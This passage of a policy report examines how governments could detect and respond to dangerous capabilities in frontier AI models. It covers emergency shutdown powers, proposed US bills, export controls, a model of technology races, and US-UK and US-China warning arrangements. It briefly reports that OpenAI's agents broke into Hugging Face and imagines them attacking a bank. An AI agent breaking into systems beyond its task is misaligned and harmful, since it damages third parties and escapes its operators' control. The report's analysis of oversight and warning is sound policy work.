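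Rasser, like Leicht and Phillips-Robins, replies that officials do not stay restrained once they are frightened. A government with no suitable institution will still act, using whatever crude powers it has. The administration had strongly opposed AI regulation, yet within two weeks of promising a voluntary system it made two models unavailable worldwide. Even David Sacks, who dismisses many warnings about AI, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore urge libertarians to design narrow powers now, before someone else designs broad ones in a crisis.

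The June episode only partly supports this argument. The government already had testers who knew Fable 5, but no rule required senior officials to wait for them to check Amazon's report, or to choose a milder remedy. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon may also explain some of the government's harshness. Two weeks later, the same administration treated OpenAI more gently without having created a new institution.

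Older cases are mixed too. In 1978, American officials issued secrecy orders to cryptographers and withdrew them after protests, which fits the argument well. But Australia had no special policy for dangerous biology when it learned of the mousepox result, and it let the researchers publish. These cases suggest that governments without suitable institutions are unpredictable and may do either too much or too little.

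Fear does seem to produce demands for stronger powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a July 2026 bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors unveiled it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is modest evidence, because a bill is easier to propose than to pass.

Creating an agency would not by itself prevent another June, because a Commerce Secretary could ignore it and send the same letter. The law would also have to forbid officials from using export controls to shut down a model at home unless the agency had confirmed the danger, with an exception of perhaps 72 hours for emergencies. Such a law would limit officials' power as well as add to it, which partly answers the worry about political abuse. The case for restraint remains strong against open-ended licensing but is considerably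 weaker against a pause that ends automatically.

### What Washington has adopted so far

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law giving any institution the power to stop a dangerous model. The executive branch relies on CAISI's agreements and the voluntary process in the June order. In October, Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House for answers about its secret framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

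Several members of Congress have proposed something close to Hassett's idea. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would start with an evaluation programme and have the Energy Secretary develop a permanent system. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in September 2026 with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

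Other senators discussed a more limited approach that month. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Two days after that report, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

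In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for a law, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A bipartisan Senate bill would instead use the government's position as a customer, requiring the defence secretary to create reporting rules and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

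Hashim and colleagues consider three proposals the most serious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main feature | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities can grow | Discussion draft with support from both parties |
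| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Incident reports and outside checks, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan |

The verification organisations would be private, so capture could take another form if developers chose and paid their examiners. The July version of Trahan's bill tried to limit this risk by having the government license and oversee the organisations, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The bill also set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

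The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining resident examiners with an emergency power. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. During that time the government could stop a model but would lack most of the new testing system meant to inform that decision. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

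## What if the capability appears abroad?

An agency in Washington can make a San Francisco developer pause a release because it can fine the company or prosecute its executives. It has no such power over a developer in Hangzhou. The agency would probably learn of a dangerous capability there when everyone else did, and if the developer had published the weights, no government could recall them.

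### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through intermediate steps before it answers, and on many mathematics and coding tests it did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models. DeepSeek published the weights and let anyone use them. A week later, investors decided that AI companies might need fewer expensive chips than expected, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

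Policymakers did not expect a Chinese company to catch up so soon or so cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. But much of the relevant information was already public, and an official who followed DeepSeek's announcements would have had two months' warning of R1. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that training models to reason in steps worked well. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online in November and released V3 in December.

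DeepSeek was trying to build a reasoning model, so R1 was not an unsought capability. As with the Soviet atomic bomb, the main surprise was when it arrived. The case is still useful because it shows what the American government could do about a foreign model that was already public.

Some federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek from official devices. This kept officials' data off the company's servers but did not affect the weights. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but within months it agreed to let sales resume. Chip controls could slow DeepSeek's later models but not affect R1, which was already out. CAISI, the government's testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, eight months after R1's release.

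If R1 had been able to write exploits as well as Mythos Preview, eight months would have been far too long. A government can test an open-weight model quickly, because it can download the model on the day of release, remove the safeguards and examine it without anyone's permission. It can then warn the companies at risk. A closed foreign model is harder to examine, because testers have only the access an ordinary account allows, and the developer can close the account.

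### Four ways to control trade in dangerous technology

Governments have usually tried to keep dangerous technology from other countries by controlling trade. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a University of Maryland report (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), describes four approaches. The last column of the table, which applies them to AI, is not from the report.

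| Approach | How it works | What it could still do once a model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral denial | One country tries to keep a technology to itself | Restrict the chips that rivals need for later models |
| Allies versus adversaries | Allies share technology with each other and withhold it from rivals | Get test results and defences to allies quickly |
| Suppliers against seekers | Countries that have the technology agree on what not to sell, and to whom | Keep the next such model from being published |
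| Cooperative management | Countries trade under agreed rules on use, with ways to check compliance | Set rules on use and exchange warnings |

During the Cold War, the United States used the first two approaches to control technology for advanced conventional weapons, with limited success. The two superpowers also cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, even to their allies. Gallagher and colleagues judge that this cooperation was weaker than some people wanted but more stable and successful than denial. They see a similar pattern in later efforts to control chemical, biological and missile technology. Denial slowed determined governments but rarely stopped them, and it encouraged some to develop the technology themselves.

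The nuclear comparison probably makes cooperation on AI look a little easier than it is. Both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states, and a bomb needs scarce materials that inspectors can count. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium except perhaps advanced chips, but a published model can run on chips people already own.

The report says that denying access to a technology is likely to fail if it consists almost entirely of code. It rates five technologies and finds denial both feasible and desirable only for hypersonic weapons, and then only to stop more countries from getting them. Controls on computer vision, which is largely software, seemed infeasible because the technology had already spread widely. The report adds that, in June 2023, the most powerful parties would have considered controls on AI neither feasible nor desirable. Washington and Beijing have since come to want some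 controls, so the doubts about feasibility have held up better than the doubts about desirability. The American order of June 2026 did work, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on computers that Anthropic could switch off.

Once a dangerous model has spread, denial can affect only its successors. Cooperative management is still possible, because countries can agree on how to use a technology they all have, but negotiating the rules can take years. In the first weeks, sharing defences with allies is the most practical of these measures. The benefit is hard to confine to allies because anyone can install a patch for open-source software, but that hardly matters if the main threat is criminals, who attack hospitals in every country.

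Suppliers would have to reach an agreement before publication. This might be easier for AI than for many older technologies, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models.

### China's proposed export controls

China took a step towards controlling exports of its technology on 16 October 2026, when two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The others include solar power and biotechnology. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the planned bans and restrictions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the exemptions.

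| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban on export | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents designed for places such as national defence and critical information infrastructure |
| Restriction | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters (mostly weights), or with certain world-leading capabilities |
| Simpler licensing | Open-source exports; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
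| No control | Use through websites, apps and programming interfaces; technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers |

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, and the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

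Unlike the American order of June, the draft lets foreigners keep using the models online. This suits companies that sell access abroad, but the controls would not stop a foreign hacker from using a dangerous model through an account. They would mainly slow the transfer of the model itself.

The size threshold, like a limit on training compute, would miss a smaller model with a dangerous skill. The clause on world-leading capabilities could cover such a model, but only if someone noticed the skill before the company published the weights. Chan names two Chinese models already above the size threshold, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max.

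If licensing delayed open-weight models, defenders everywhere would have more time, beyond the few months by which such models already lag, but foreign testers would lose a chance to examine the weights. Beijing might learn of a dangerous capability months before anyone else, and no reported provision of the draft would require it to warn other governments. AsiaOne reports that Chinese authorities had already talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

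### When does knowing more make a race safer?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that rival governments can either raise or lower the risk of disaster by telling each other what their technology can do.

1. Two states compete to build a powerful new military technology. Each has a research capability *x*, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a known maximum.
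2. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*.
3. The first state wins with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))). The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead matters.
4. The winner puts the technology into use. It works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.
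5. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures the enmity between them.

The more decisive a race is (the higher *m* is), the more a state improves its chance of winning by cutting corners on safety. Suppose two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% if *m* is 1, to 65% if *m* is 6, and to 88% if *m* is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous. Greater enmity also makes states less careful, because losing to a hated rival seems almost as bad as a disaster.

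How information about capabilities affects safety depends on the gap between the states. When both know they are close, each cuts safety to get ahead, but if they know they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to take risks and the leader can be careful. A state that knows only its own capability chooses more safety the stronger it is, since it is more likely to be ahead.

On average, public knowledge is safer in less decisive races but can be more dangerous in very decisive ones. In one example with high enmity, the change from safer to more dangerous happens at an *m* of about 6. The risk never increases if neither state knows even its own capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help. But a government cannot choose this ignorance once its testers have seen what a model can do.

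The model does not include a sudden jump in capability, but its formulas can show the effect of one. In the most decisive race, if both capabilities are public, the leader's safety is the gap between the two states' capabilities divided by *η*, up to 1. If capabilities are private, each state's safety is *x* / (1 + *η*), again up to 1. The table uses made-up capability values and an *η* of 0.9.

| Situation | Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk of disaster if both know | Risk if each knows only its own |
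|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any jump | 1.0 | 0.4 | 33% | 47% |
| The laggard nearly catches up | 1.0 | 0.9 | 89% | 47% |
| The leader pulls further ahead | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0% | 32% |

Publicity therefore makes the race safer when a jump puts the leader further ahead, and much more dangerous when it brings the laggard level. These percentages are not estimates for AI, since nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is or the enmity between the countries in it.

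The model has some historical support. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed the United States that it was slightly behind. President Eisenhower then prioritised an American programme he had previously allowed to drift. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and did not set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

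The evidence from AI fits the model only partly. R1 was a public jump by a laggard, and within a week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring some releases forward. That fits the model, though it does not show that OpenAI reduced its safety work. Mythos Preview was a public jump by the leader, which under the model should have discouraged competitors, but AsiaOne reports that it worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Those companies may have thought a lead of several months was small enough to close.

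The model also leaves out two things that matter for unsought capabilities. First, its disasters happen only when a state uses its own technology, which fits a laboratory accident or a loss of control better than a criminal using published weights. Second, nobody in it can build a defence, so it leaves out the benefit of a warning that lets a foreign government repair its power grid. Governments could get much of this benefit by telling each other which products are at risk and how to protect them, without announcing how close the race is.

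### Should American agencies test models before British ones?

Allies have the strongest reasons to share what they find, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI, the British testing institute, until the American government had tested them. According to Koopman's report for the London newspaper City AM, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, "because they're American companies", and described this as its policy for every new frontier model.

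Politico reported the request on 24 September. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, but the White House did not reply to either outlet (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. He said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to give more partners at home and abroad access as quickly as possible.

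Britain had been refused before. Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that, during the June shutdown, White House officials saw "zero chance" of exempting Britain from the limits on Anthropic's models.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had dropped its September request by 11 October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the reversal followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House had not yet publicly confirmed the change, but AISI later tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, which suggests that access returned.

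Washington had some good reasons for the request. Every extra laboratory with access gives spies another chance to steal a model, and a government will want to protect its own networks first. But hackers can use an American model to attack British hospitals as easily as American ones. AISI's tests also help the United States, because a second team may find what the first one missed. AISI published much of the best public evidence on what Mythos Preview could do.

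A short American head start would do Britain little harm, as long as it had a fixed end. If American agencies had a new model to themselves for three days, AISI could still do useful work in a 30-day review, but an open-ended wait could use up the whole period before release. The episode also shows that Britain's warning is fragile because it depends on voluntary access, which another government can interrupt with a request to two companies.

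### What could reach another government within days?

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to test each other's secret models, but they have begun to set up a way to exchange warnings. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That omission probably made agreement easier.

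Five days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which schedule the next exchange for November or earlier. The American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because President Trump prefers that term.

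EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November and also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

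A hotline, a duty to notify and shared testing would help in different ways, and the table gives a rough judgment of what each could achieve in a crisis.

| Arrangement | What it could deliver within days | What governments must settle beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | An explanation of an attack, or a request to stop a system, within hours | Who answers, and whom they can call for technical help | Neither side has to tell the truth |
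| Mutual notification | A warning within a day of a confirmed finding | What triggers a notice and what it must contain | A state may prefer to keep a useful capability secret |
| Shared testing | A second opinion within days or weeks | Secure access, common tests and the developer's consent | It requires a level of trust found mainly between allies |

A hotline would be most useful when one country could mistake an accident for an attack. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government. American officials could have called to explain what was happening and help the bank block the agents, but this would have worked only if OpenAI had told them about it and the Chinese officials had believed them.

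Mutual notification could do more to lengthen warning time, because it doesn't depend on the other side asking the right question. Governments can also agree on it quickly after a scare. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, countries adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. But other countries can measure radiation that crosses their borders, so a government that hides a nuclear accident is likely to be caught. A dangerous capability in an unreleased model would be easier to hide, because nobody abroad can detect what a company's testers have discovered.

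Like California's reporting law, the agreement between Washington and Beijing covers incidents rather than discoveries made in testing. To cover unsought capabilities, the two governments would also have to agree to report certain discoveries, such as a confirmed finding that a model can defeat a protection used in both countries. DNA screening would be a good place to start, because neither government gains much from terrorists being able to order a dangerous virus. One government could tell the other about a weakness in the screening without describing the model that found it.

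Hacking skill is harder for the two countries to warn each other about, because both countries' intelligence services could use it. If Washington told Beijing about an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, it might be giving Chinese spies a way into American networks, and Beijing would have the same worry. Each could instead notify the other when the patch comes out and advise it on which systems to update first. The other country would have no time to exploit the flaw in secret, but its hospitals and power companies could start installing the patch that day.
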